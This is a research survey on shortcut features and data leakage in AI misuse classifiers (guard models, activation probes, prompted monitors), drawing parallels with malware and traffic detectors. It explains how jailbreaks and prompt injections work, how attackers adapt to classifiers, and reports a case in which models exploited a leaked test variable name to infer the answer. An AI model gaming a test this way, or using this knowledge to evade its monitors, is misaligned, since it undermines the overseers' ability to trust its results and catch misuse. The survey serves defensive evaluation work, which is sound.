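# Shortcut Features and Dataset Leakage in AI Misuse Classifiers: Do the Known Pitfalls of Machine Learning for Security Apply?

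## What misuse classifiers do and which pitfalls might affect them

A misuse classifier is an automatic system that scores a prompt, a response, a conversation or an account for harmful use of an AI model. AI companies use them to detect requests for help with weapons or hacking, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and instructions that a third party has planted in a document the model will read. When the score is high enough, the company can block the request, send it to a weaker model or ban the account.

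Computer security has used machine learning for much longer for a similar job, detecting malicious software and hostile network traffic. Detectors in that field have often scored well in tests for reasons that had nothing to do with attacks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which most of the attacks in a dataset of network traffic come from one region of the network. A detector trained on this data may learn to recognize that region's IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) instead of the attacks themselves. It would then score well on tests drawn from the same data but miss attacks from elsewhere.

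Misuse classifiers could go wrong in the same way. Developers often build training data by pooling public datasets, many of which contain only malicious or only harmless text. In the benchmark from *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), for example, six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. A classifier can then get a near-perfect score by learning that text formatted like WildJailbreak, a collection of attack prompts, is malicious and that text formatted like the Enron archive of office emails is harmless. Testing is needed to determine whether this and the other known faults of security machine learning occur in misuse classifiers, and how much damage they do.

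### What the classifier reads

The simplest input for a misuse classifier is a single prompt. Other classifiers read the model's response, and public datasets differ on which of the two they label. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which reports results on both BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0, notes that BeaverTails labels whether a response is harmful, while AEGIS 2.0 labels prompts, so scores on the two datasets measure different tasks.

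Some misuse shows only over a whole conversation. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár, Engels and colleagues built a dataset of exchanges that open with ambiguous security questions and turn explicitly malicious several messages later. Other misuse shows only across an account's whole activity, or across several accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful workflow. For accounts it rates as higher risk, OpenAI makes the model refuse more and gives its monitors more context. Public data on accounts is much harder to find. All of Fomin's datasets label inputs to a model rather than users.

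### Three designs

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. According to *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on Polish-language classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern of classifying a prompt or a response against a list of hazard categories that the operator can adapt. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters and covers 14 categories. Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. *GLiGuard* (2026) groups WildGuard, ShieldGemma, PolyGuard and NeMo Guard with these models. All of these guards are separate models, so each check requires an additional model call, as *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) points out.

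A probe avoids most of that cost. While a language model processes text it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the score of a text with $n$ tokens is

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$ and $w$ is a list of weights that training has fixed. If the score passes a threshold, the system intervenes. The monitored model has already computed every $x_j$ in the course of its normal work, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. The probe in *Safety Beyond the Interface* is more elaborate than this one, with six layers, and still has only 12.6 million parameters, or 0.16% of the size of the model it monitors.

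A prompted classifier is a general language model given written instructions to judge whether text is harmful, with no training for the task. Google DeepMind's version adds the user's text to a fixed prompt, sends it to a Gemini model and reads the answer. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a monitor as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of serving each request. They recommend a cascade, in which a probe classifies the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to the prompted classifier.

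OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models fall between these designs. OpenAI trained them to label content according to a policy that the operator supplies at the time of use. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better. This is one reason developers still collect labelled data, and why faults in that data still matter.

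The design also affects which faults are possible. Guard models and probes learn from labelled examples and can pick up accidental patterns in them. A prompted classifier has no training set for the task, but the test set may have been in the underlying language model's original training data. Whoever wrote the instructions may also have revised them after seeing how earlier drafts performed on the test set.

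Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deployed system. Classifiers check for biology tasks that Anthropic restricts and for harmful output from its model Claude Fable 5. When one fires, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The training data come from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and restrict. At launch the classifier blocked almost all biology. Anthropic later rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier on new data produced from them, which cut the number of biology requests sent to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests.

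### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A harmful request asks outright for restricted help. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model past its safety training, for example by framing the request as role-play or putting it in code. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model processes, such as an email or a web page, to take over the model's behaviour. OpenAI also counts a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions as a "direct" prompt injection, but here the term covers only the hidden kind.

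Datasets do not always separate disguised harmful requests from plain ones. JailbreakDB, which *SoK* (2025) compiled from 48 sources, labels 445,752 prompts of both kinds "jailbreak", and only a separate column records which are disguised. A classifier trained on the main label alone gets credit for recognising either the disguise or the harmful content, and its score does not show how much each contributed.

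Most public studies of detectors focus on jailbreaks and injections. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), for instance, uses a held-out set of 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts, and *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) draws on nine jailbreak collections. Kramár and colleagues are an exception, since their classifiers must judge whether someone asking a security question is preparing an attack. Applying the public evidence to classifiers that judge a user's intent therefore requires an argument.

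Evidence from jailbreak detection may carry over to detecting harmful intent because the same shortcut can arise in both. If every harmful example comes from one set of sources and every harmless one from another, a classifier can learn to recognize the sources, whether the harmful examples are role-play jailbreaks or questions about pathogens. One argument against carrying the evidence over is that jailbreaks have a recognizable form and intent mostly does not. Arp and colleagues note that a correlation can be spurious in one setting and a valid signal in another. An elaborate role-play frame is real evidence of a jailbreak but poor evidence that someone wants to build a weapon, because a person who wants that may ask plainly, and novelists use role-play too.

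Intent classifiers also face more hard negatives, meaning harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. One of Google DeepMind's examples is a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a particular software flaw. Anthropic cites the blood-pressure drug captopril, whose developers first had to isolate the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist and a poisoner could send identically worded questions about that work, so the text alone could not distinguish them. The jailbreak studies therefore give good reason to look for the same faults in intent classifiers, but no estimate of how large those faults will be.

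### How a test score can mislead

A shortcut feature is a property that separates the classes in a dataset but has no stable connection with the thing to be detected. For example, email formatting is a shortcut feature if all the emails in the training data happen to be harmless. When the property reveals which dataset an example came from, the classifier is using source identity. Trigger words are another kind of shortcut. They are words common in attacks, such as "ignore" or "kill", and they can lead a classifier to flag harmless text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a result that fits this pattern. WildGuard scored within a tenth of a point of the best guard model on mixed test sets, but it passed only 77% of harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Llama Guard 3 scored lower on the mixed sets but passed 95% of those harmless prompts.

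Data leakage means training or tuning a model with information that would not be available in real use, including test data. For example, a developer who computes word-frequency weights over a whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets leaks a little information about the test data into training. In label leakage, an input feature reveals the label. OpenAI found a case in a biology test in which its models had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many did. The name of one of the test's environment variables contained "single_true", and some intermediate versions of the model inferred from it that only one protein would bind.

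Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is later used on. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple averaging probe on short prompts, and it missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks embedded in very long prompts, because a few harmful sentences barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Researchers can simulate a shift with a leave-one-dataset-out test, in which they train on all datasets but one and test on the one left out.

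### The measures

The usual measures are all calculated from counts like these, which describe an imaginary classifier that reads 10,100 prompts. The proportions follow an example from Arp and colleagues.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real misuse that the classifier flags, here 99 of 100, or 99%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real misuse, here 99 of 199, or just under half. Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of all items that are misuse, here about 1%. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.66 here.

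Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is nearly useless at this prevalence. The classifier gets 9,999 prompts right, but a program that never flagged anything would get 10,000 right.

AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It depends on the individual scores, so the table only gives bounds on it. Pairing each of the 100 harmful prompts with each of the 10,000 harmless ones gives a million pairs. In 99 × 9,900 = 980,100 of them, the harmful prompt is above the threshold and the harmless one is below it, so AUC is at least 0.98. In 1 × 100 = 100 pairs the reverse is true, so AUC is at most 0.9999. A classifier can therefore have an AUC above 0.98 even though half the prompts it flags are harmless. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the same classifier's precision would be 99%.

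In practice, a company that reviews only flagged traffic can't fill in the whole table. It learns the 99 and the 100 but never finds the one miss, so it can calculate precision but not recall. This error, which arises when no one labels the missed misuse, is called verification bias.

### Ten pitfalls, read as predictions

Arp and colleagues listed ten common faults in how researchers build and test learning-based security systems, and supported the list with a review of 30 papers and experiments in four areas of security. None of the 30 papers concerned the misuse of language models. The last column of the table below is therefore a testable prediction, extrapolated from their list, of the form each fault would take in misuse detection.

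| Pitfall | The fault in general | Predicted form in misuse detection |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | Tests use public jailbreak collections and synthetic prompts, and scores drop on a provider's real traffic |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable | Language models supply many labels, and classifiers copy their mistakes without any loss of test score |
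| Data snooping | Training draws on information unavailable in practice | Near-copies of the same attack sit in training and test data, and scores fall when researchers remove them |
| Spurious correlations | Artefacts unrelated to the problem separate the classes | Classifiers rely on source identity and trigger words, so they fail on unseen datasets and flag harmless lookalikes |
| Biased parameter selection | Final settings depend on the test set | Developers pick thresholds, layers or instructions using test data, and the false-positive rate changes on new data |
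| Inappropriate baseline | Few or no comparisons with simpler methods | Word counts or prompt length do nearly as well as a guard model on the same test |
| Inappropriate measures | Measures ignore rare attacks or the need for few false alarms | Classifiers with similar AUC or F1 differ widely in recall at a false-positive rate that a provider could accept |
| Base-rate fallacy | Readers of the results ignore how rare attacks are | Most flags in real use are false, even at a false-positive rate that looks tiny |
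| Lab-only evaluation | No test under realistic conditions | Classifiers tested on short single prompts do worse on long documents and whole conversations |
| Inappropriate threat model | The evaluation leaves out attackers who adapt | Recall on a fixed list of attacks collapses once attackers can probe the classifier |

The prediction about base rates follows almost directly from the rarity of misuse, but the one about spurious correlations could easily fail. A malware detector usually starts with no knowledge of what software is for, whereas a guard model starts from a language model that has been trained on a great deal of text and may well represent what a request means. If so, the classifier has less need of a shortcut. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a newer list of pitfalls for research on language models, argues instead that models with so many parameters can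 memorise and exploit subtle patterns that have no causal link to the task. Both arguments are plausible, and only experiments can show which effect is larger.

Data snooping looks harder to avoid in misuse classifiers than it was in malware detectors. A researcher who trains a malware detector from scratch can keep the test files out of the training data. Someone who adapts an existing language model often cannot find out what data it was trained on, and Evertz and colleagues warn that this data may include the test set. The source of label inaccuracy also differs. Malware researchers have often taken their labels from services that collect the verdicts of antivirus programs, which do not always agree. In jailbreak research, a language model often assigns the labels, and the classifier under test may be built on a similar model.

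Biased parameter selection, by contrast, can mostly be avoided with discipline. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on validation data that differ in kind from the test data, which is stricter than usual practice. However, they also swept thresholds on the test data to plot the cost and accuracy of their cascades, arguing that this was acceptable because only one parameter varied. The risk seems small, but this is the kind of step the prediction is about.

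AI companies may also avoid some of these faults that academic researchers cannot. They have real traffic, so sampling bias and lab-only evaluation should affect them less. Google DeepMind included user traffic, with personal details removed, among its harmless examples. However, security experts wrote or selected its short attack prompts, and its longer attack conversations were synthetic. Companies may therefore have an advantage on false positives but a much smaller one on recall, so it is worth testing the predictions separately on public detectors and on the companies' own.

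## Experiments and surveys on malware, traffic and code classifiers

The broadest evidence on how often these faults occur is the review by Arp and colleagues of 30 papers from four leading security conferences over ten years. The papers cover malware, network intrusion, vulnerable code, social-network abuse and several other topics. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Their ratings agreed well even before those discussions (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83). The reviewers sided with the paper in doubtful cases, and they did not count a fault if the paper had corrected it or narrowed its claims to allow for it.

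Every paper had at least three of the ten faults. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. Inappropriate threat models, lab-only evaluations and inappropriate measures each affected more than half. Only 22% of the instances of these faults were discussed in the paper where they occurred.

These figures include partial cases. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the study, reports that sampling bias was fully present in 60% of papers, data snooping in 57% and spurious correlations in 20%. The last figure is probably too low, because the reviewers often could not tell whether a classifier relied on a spurious correlation when its developers had not tried to explain its decisions.

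Arp and colleagues also asked 135 researchers who wrote the reviewed papers for their views. The 49 who replied had written 13 of the 30 papers, and they agreed with the findings 63% of the time on average. The reviewers had picked prominent uses of machine learning across a range of topics rather than a random sample of papers, so the percentages describe well-regarded work better than they describe the whole field.

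A fault can be present and do little harm, so Arp and colleagues reran published systems from four areas of security to measure its effect.

### Four published systems, tested again

The Android experiment is the closest parallel to pooled prompt datasets. AndroZoo is a research collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. About 80% of the apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus scanners come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who samples harmless and malicious apps from the collection without checking their origin will therefore get most of the harmless ones from Google Play and most of the malicious ones from Chinese app stores.

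Arp and colleagues built two datasets around the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play, adding 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores to one and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. They trained a simple linear classifier on each, using the features of two published detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS. With DREBIN's features, recall (the share of malware detected) was 0.964 when the malware came from the Chinese stores and 0.846 when it came from Google Play. With OPSEQS's features, recall fell from 0.883 to 0.734. Accuracy with DREBIN's features fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one. The address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards a harmless verdict.

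The main reason is unlikely to be that malware on Google Play is harder to spot, having got past Google's own checks. In another experiment, they trained DREBIN on one store at a time, with harmless and malicious apps from the same store, and got an F1 of 0.879 for Google Play, 0.838 for the Chinese store Anzhi and 0.807 for AppChina. In this setup, malware from the Chinese stores was no easier to separate from harmless apps than Google Play malware was. The difference between the stores most likely contributed a good deal to the F1 of 0.97 on the dataset that mixed them.

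Scores seem to be more inflated the more closely an example's source predicts its class. A random sample from all of AndroZoo, where every store supplies some of both classes, gave an F1 of 0.885, barely higher than for Google Play alone. The large effect appeared when all the malware came from one group of stores and all the harmless apps from another. Prompt benchmarks such as Fomin's can be close to this complete separation, because most of their datasets contain only one class.

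The second experiment was on VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Arp and colleagues used 39,757 code snippets, 26% of them labelled vulnerable, and found that some buffer sizes occurred almost entirely in one class. For example, of the 116 buffers of size 32, 115 were in snippets without a vulnerability. They then used an explanation method to score how much each token contributed to a decision. Brackets, commas and generic number tokens were among the most important, and the researchers concluded that the network relied on combinations of artefacts.

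The buffer sizes themselves are weak support for that conclusion, because VulDeePecker's preprocessing replaces numbers with generic tokens such as "INT1", so the network's input doesn't show whether a buffer has size 32 or 1,024. Arp and colleagues point out that this replacement can also make it impossible to tell from a processed snippet whether an overflow occurs, in which case the snippet's label is no longer reliable.

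A comparison with a simple baseline gives stronger evidence. A linear classifier that uses only which three-token sequences occur in a snippet reached a recall of 0.963 at a false-positive rate of 2.9%. VulDeePecker, with 18 times as many parameters, reached 0.818 at the same rate. This difference would not have shown up in a comparison of AUCs alone, which were almost identical at 0.986 and 0.984. A high score on this dataset is therefore no evidence that a model follows the logic of the code, though the result does not show which cues the network uses.

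In the third experiment, classifiers had to identify which of 204 programmers wrote a piece of code. The data came from Google Code Jam, a timed contest in which everyone solves the same eight problems. Contestants save time by pasting in a personal template, much of which a given solution never uses. When Arp and colleagues deleted the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained, the two methods' accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original.

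Deleting a cue from the test data alone measures how much the trained classifier relies on it, and partly how much altered input hurts its performance. Retraining without the cue measures how well a classifier can perform without it. The authorship classifiers relied heavily on templates but performed nearly as well when retrained without them. If misuse classifiers behave similarly, removing a shortcut from the training data could fix much of the problem with little loss of performance.

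The last experiment used a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices, as it spread through a small network of three PCs and nine other devices. KITSUNE, a detector built from an ensemble of neural networks, computes 115 features for every packet. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the lower and upper quartiles of that count in clean traffic, the rule raises an alarm whenever the count falls outside the range

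$$\left[\,Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1),\;\; Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)\,\right]$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the attack packets and KITSUNE 88.2%. The rule did so well because the attack in this recording begins after 74 minutes with a conspicuous jump in traffic, and all harmless activity appears to stop at the same moment. Arp and colleagues argue that this recording therefore cannot justify the more complex detector. They do not claim that counting packets would catch Mirai in a real network, or that KITSUNE fails on other attacks.

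To test the effect of wrong labels, they also randomly flipped 9.7% of the labels in DREBIN's training data, which cut its F1 from 0.95 to 0.73. An existing cleaning method found 84% of the flipped labels and brought F1 back to 0.93. There is little reason to expect the method to find errors as readily when a labelling tool makes the same mistake every time, because those errors look consistent.

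Arp and colleagues chose all four areas from their own research fields and picked systems they could reproduce, so the effect sizes are not averages for security research. The experiments still show that the faults can change how good each detector looks and which of two looks better.

### Testing on malware from the future

In the Android experiment, Arp and colleagues ignored the apps' dates when they split the data, and they acknowledge that this probably inflated both detectors' scores. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) had already studied this problem in *TESSERACT*. They attribute much of the success of published Android malware detectors, whose F1 scores had reached 0.99, to two biases in how researchers build their tests.

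Splitting apps at random into training and test sets introduces temporal bias, because some training apps will be newer than some test apps. The detector can then learn from later members of a malware family before being tested on the earliest ones, an advantage it would not have in real use.

The other, spatial bias, arises when the mix of malware and benign apps in training or testing differs from the mix in real use. A common form is a test set with too much malware, which raises precision, and therefore F1, even though the detector has not changed.

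Pendlebury and colleagues proposed rules for building tests that avoid both biases, and built them into a free evaluation tool. They used it to test three Android detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. An extended version of the paper, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even regular retraining may not keep a detector's performance steady.

In *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, a commentary on the review by Arp and colleagues, Biggio (2024) explains why security data goes out of date quickly. The monitored systems change, for example through operating-system updates, and attackers keep looking for ways around the detector. Both causes apply to AI misuse. Companies replace their models every few months, and people who write jailbreaks drop the ones that stop working. A random split of jailbreaks collected over two years would therefore have the same flaw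 as a random split of Android apps.

### Encrypted traffic and the choice of split

A more recent case, the classification of encrypted internet traffic, is closer in method to misuse classifiers because it uses large pretrained models. Most internet traffic is now encrypted, so network operators want to infer which website or app it belongs to without reading its contents. Researchers have adapted language-model designs such as BERT to this task and reported accuracies of up to 98%. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) retested several of these models.

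The main fault was how earlier studies split the data. Of the eight earlier models that Zhao and colleagues list, four came from studies that assigned individual packets to training or test data at random, so packets from the same flow (the sequence of packets that make up one connection) ended up in both. When Zhao and colleagues kept each flow entirely in either the training or the test data, accuracy on a task with 120 websites barely reached 40%. That is far better than guessing, which would be right less than 1% of the time, but a simple baseline matched or beat every pretrained model. When they froze the pretrained part of each earlier model and trained only a final classification layer, accuracy fell below 30%. Most of what the models had appeared to have learned about traffic came from the labelled data for the task, not from pretraining.

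The leak comes from packet fields unrelated to the website. For example, a TCP connection starts counting its data from a random number, so all its packets carry sequence numbers with the same leading digits. A model that has seen some of a connection's packets in training can recognise the rest by those digits and repeat the label. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe et al., 2025), a survey of traffic classifiers unrelated to the jailbreak study of the same name, describes several such fields. None of the studies it surveyed had masked them.

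They also tested which parts of the input two of the pretrained models, ET-BERT and YaTC, relied on. They replaced part of the input with random values, retrained the model and tested it again on tasks with ten classes. Randomising the hardware addresses, IP addresses and port numbers cut ET-BERT's average accuracy from 96% to 51% and YaTC's from 90% to 62%. When they left only the encrypted contents, ET-BERT scored between 9% and 14%, about the same as guessing. YaTC did somewhat better, but its accuracy rose when they overwrote the encrypted bytes with a constant, so it had been using the length of the contents and not any pattern in them.

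The datasets also had problems. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that 98.9% of the sessions in ISCXVPN2016 and 94.7% of those in USTC-TFC2016, two popular "encrypted" datasets, were not encrypted. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026) point out in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* that the harmless traffic in USTC-TFC2016 comes from a simulation appliance and the malware traffic from real networks. Pooled prompt data can have a similar fault when harmless and harmful examples come from different sources. Six of the eight earlier models listed by Zhao and colleagues used USTC-TFC2016.

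Keeping flows whole has since become more common. *NetCoFi* (2026), which proposes a new traffic classifier, mainly uses flow-level splits to separate training from test data. But *FlowCLIP* (2026) warns that even a random split of whole flows can put nearly identical samples on both sides, and Sharma and colleagues show how much this problem depends on the dataset. They trained one model under several splits of two datasets. One has 75 recordings of mobile apps on a 5G network, each containing a single app, and the other has four weeks of traffic from a national research network. The table gives the model's F1 averaged over classes.

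| Split between training and test data | 5G recordings | National network |
|---|---|---|
| Random flows | 0.992 | 0.781 |
| No recording session (5G) or day (national network) on both sides | 0.567 | 0.780 |
| No server on both sides | 0.637 | 0.588 |

On the 5G data, a random split lets the model identify the recording and infer the app from it. On the national network, training and testing on different days doesn't change the results, and only holding out servers reveals the weakness. The stricter split suited to one dataset would not control for the shortcut in the other.

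The fall from 0.992 to 0.567 probably overstates the effect of the leak. Some apps have only one or two recordings, so holding out a recording can remove an app from training altogether. In one split, the "metaverse" class had only Zepeto in training and all of Roblox in the test set. The model then had to generalise to a new app as well as a new recording, which is harder. Leave-one-dataset-out tests of misuse classifiers have the same problem when the omitted dataset contains a kind of attack that no other dataset has.

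Sharma and colleagues found another leak in an earlier version of their own work, which merged the two collections. The network protocol column was 0 in 11,985 rows, and 99.9% of those rows belonged to one class. Only one of their preprocessing scripts produced this value, which it wrote when it failed to read the field. Merging prompt datasets with a separate script for each could create the same kind of marker, for example if the scripts handle line breaks or missing fields differently.

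### Intrusion detectors on a second network

In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) trained intrusion detectors on traffic from one network and tested them on traffic from another. They used an Australian dataset, UNSW-NB15, and a Canadian one, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, in versions that describe every flow with the same features. They balanced each dataset to contain equal numbers of attacks and harmless flows. The detectors were XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, and RoBERTa, a small language model that read each flow's features as text.

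| Training data | Test data | XGBoost F1 | RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | Australian | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Canadian | Canadian | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| Australian | Canadian | 0.812 | 0.658 |
| Canadian | Australian | 0.073 | 0.060 |

RoBERTa's F1 of 0.658 is slightly worse than that of a program that flags everything. On a test set that is half attacks, such a program has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. RoBERTa flagged 78% of the harmless Canadian traffic.

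Part of the problem was a packet field called time-to-live. The sender's operating system sets it to a standard starting value and each network hop lowers it by one, so it gives some indication of which machine sent the packet. In the Australian data, the attacks came from different machines than the harmless traffic, so a detector could learn to classify traffic by which machine sent it and ignore what the traffic did.

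Even without that field, XGBoost trained on the Australian data scored only 0.05 on the Canadian data. Removing packet lengths as well lowered the score to 0.03, but it rose to 0.81 when Atif and Ali also dropped three features describing the state of the connection. The F1 on Australian test data stayed at 0.997 throughout, so testing on the same dataset would not have revealed the problem. Atif and Ali tentatively suggest that packet lengths carry information about both the equipment and the attack, so removing them without the connection features discarded useful information and left other traces of the equipment in the data.

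The score of 0.81 is probably optimistic, because Atif and Ali chose the final set of features by its score on the Canadian data and then reported that same score. This is a form of biased parameter selection. XGBoost scored 0.07 when trained on the Canadian data and tested on the Australian data, a direction they had not used to choose the features. The attacks in the two datasets also differ greatly. Many of the Canadian ones flood a target with traffic, while the Australian ones are mostly quieter, and Atif and Ali suspect that a detector trained on floods learns to rely on traffic volume.

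RoBERTa did better on a different test, in which Atif and Ali altered the attacks in the Australian data by moving their features towards those of average harmless traffic. When they moved them halfway, XGBoost's F1 fell to 0.77 and RoBERTa's only to 0.94. They trained RoBERTa just once per condition, and a real attacker might not be able to produce all the altered flows. Still, XGBoost did worse against disguised attacks despite doing better on an unfamiliar network, and the two models had scored equally on the ordinary test.

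### When is a cue spurious?

Malware is more common in some app stores than in others, so one could argue that the store is a legitimate sign of risk for Android detectors to use, much as a bank may use the country of a payment. On this view, removing the cue makes the detector worse.

Arp and colleagues reply that researchers must first define the objective and then check whether what the system has learned serves it. They hold that a robust malware detector should learn features related to malicious activity, and the store an app comes from is not such a feature. A tool that ranks apps for an analyst to review has a different objective and could reasonably use the store.

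This seems right, but a stated objective does not settle every case. Even a tool for ranking risks needs to weight the cue by how predictive it is in practice. In the first Android dataset, the store separated the classes perfectly because the experimenters had assembled the data that way. In reality, some malware is on Google Play, and most apps in Chinese stores may well be harmless. Statistical methods can correct for a skewed sample, but researchers generally need to know how likely each example was to be included, and Arp and colleagues note that security researchers rarely do.

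A cue also has to keep working on new data. In the national-network data used by Sharma and colleagues, the server's address alone gave an F1 of 0.77 under a random split but only 0.03 for servers absent from the training data. The address is therefore useful for recognising traffic to known servers, but not for classifying new ones. Attackers can also exploit such cues. A malware author who learns that play.google.com counts as a sign of harmlessness can add the address to an app.

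Some features cannot be sorted into legitimate and spurious, as the packet lengths in the intrusion study suggest. This will also be true of some cues in AI misuse. The country an account connects from might justify a closer look at the account, but it is poor evidence that a particular prompt asks for help with a weapon. A provider could sensibly use it to decide which accounts to review and exclude it when classifying prompts.

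### Methods for finding shortcuts

The most direct method is to take harmless and malicious examples from the same source, as in the Google Play experiment, so that a classifier cannot infer the label from the source. This is harder for prompts than for apps because many public prompt collections contain only attacks. A provider's own traffic contains both classes, but someone has to find and label the attacks in it.

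Testing one suspicious property at a time takes much less work. Before training their model, Sharma and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to a single identifier, such as the recording a flow came from, and checked how well it predicted the label. On the 5G data under a random split, the tree reached an F1 of 0.983 from the recording alone. They recommend choosing a split under which no such identifier helps predict the label. For prompts, the equivalent test would be to predict the label from length, formatting or language alone. The method can miss leaks spread over many features, which Atif and Ali appear to have encountered.

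A simple baseline evaluates the dataset more than the model. If counting packets or short token sequences works as well as a neural network, the test is too easy to show what the network adds. The network may still have learned something more general, but only a harder test could show that.

Splitting by date or by group requires records of when each example appeared and what it shares with others, such as a connection, an author or a template. Many datasets lack these records. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) recommends recording which addresses and connections appear on both sides of a split, because the split's name does not guarantee what it separates. For jailbreaks, it would often be the template that has to stay on one side, since people paste many different requests into the same one.

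Explanation methods can reveal cues that nobody thought to test, and they work best when each feature is meaningful on its own. In the Android classifier, play.google.com was an obvious sign of a shortcut. In VulDeePecker, the same kind of analysis highlighted brackets and commas, which Arp and colleagues found hard to interpret. Guard models also read text as tokens, so a list of their most influential tokens may be just as hard to interpret unless researchers test whether changing those tokens changes the verdict.

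## Tests on datasets and attack types the classifier never saw

In the Android experiment, a detector appeared to perform best when its harmless and malicious apps came from different stores. Fomin looked for the same effect in prompts, using a benchmark that pools about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Of these prompts, 47% are malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails and tool outputs, and attempts to extract a secret password. Most of the harmless prompts come from collections of everyday instructions and an archive of office emails.

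Fomin trained probes on the activations of four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of Qwen-3.5. Each probe is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of activations into a probability that the prompt is an attack. It uses the activations at the end of the user's message, when the model has processed everything before that point, including any developer instructions.

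### How the source gives away the label

The Mosscap dataset, from the security company Lakera, records people trying to make a model reveal a password. Fomin's version has 10,114 prompts, including 114 from a similar Lakera dataset. All are attacks, and all have the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which contains the password LIGHTHOUSE and tells the model not to reveal it. A probe that detects this system prompt can label all of Mosscap correctly without using the user's request.

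A classifier can learn to label every prompt with the LIGHTHOUSE system prompt as an attack, because the benchmark contains no harmless questions under those instructions. This rule never produces an error in training, and a test on other Mosscap prompts would not expose it because it holds for them too. The Enron emails are all harmless, so the classifier can also learn to label any Enron email as harmless.

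A prompt's source is less useful for predicting its label when the dataset mixes attacks with harmless prompts. Jayavibhav, for example, contains jailbreaks, hijacked instructions and harmless prompts. About half of its prompts are attacks, so knowing that a prompt comes from Jayavibhav doesn't help predict the label.

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% using a processed version of them, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. This shows that the shortcut is available to the probes, but not that they use it. An office email and a trivia question differ in so many ways that almost any useful representation of text would separate them.

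### Leaving one dataset out

Ordinary cross-validation cannot reveal whether a probe depends on the source. It shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts and tests on each part a classifier trained on the other four, so every dataset is on both sides of the split. The leave-one-dataset-out test divides the data differently:

1. Set aside one whole dataset, including its harmless prompts if it has any.
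2. Train a new classifier on all the others.
3. Score every prompt in the omitted dataset.
4. Put that dataset back, set aside the next one, and continue until each has had its turn.
5. Calculate accuracy for each dataset and AUC over all the scores together.

Merging the small Lakera dataset into Mosscap left Fomin with 17 datasets, and so 17 rounds of training per model. The AUCs were as follows.

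| Monitored model | Cross-validation | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

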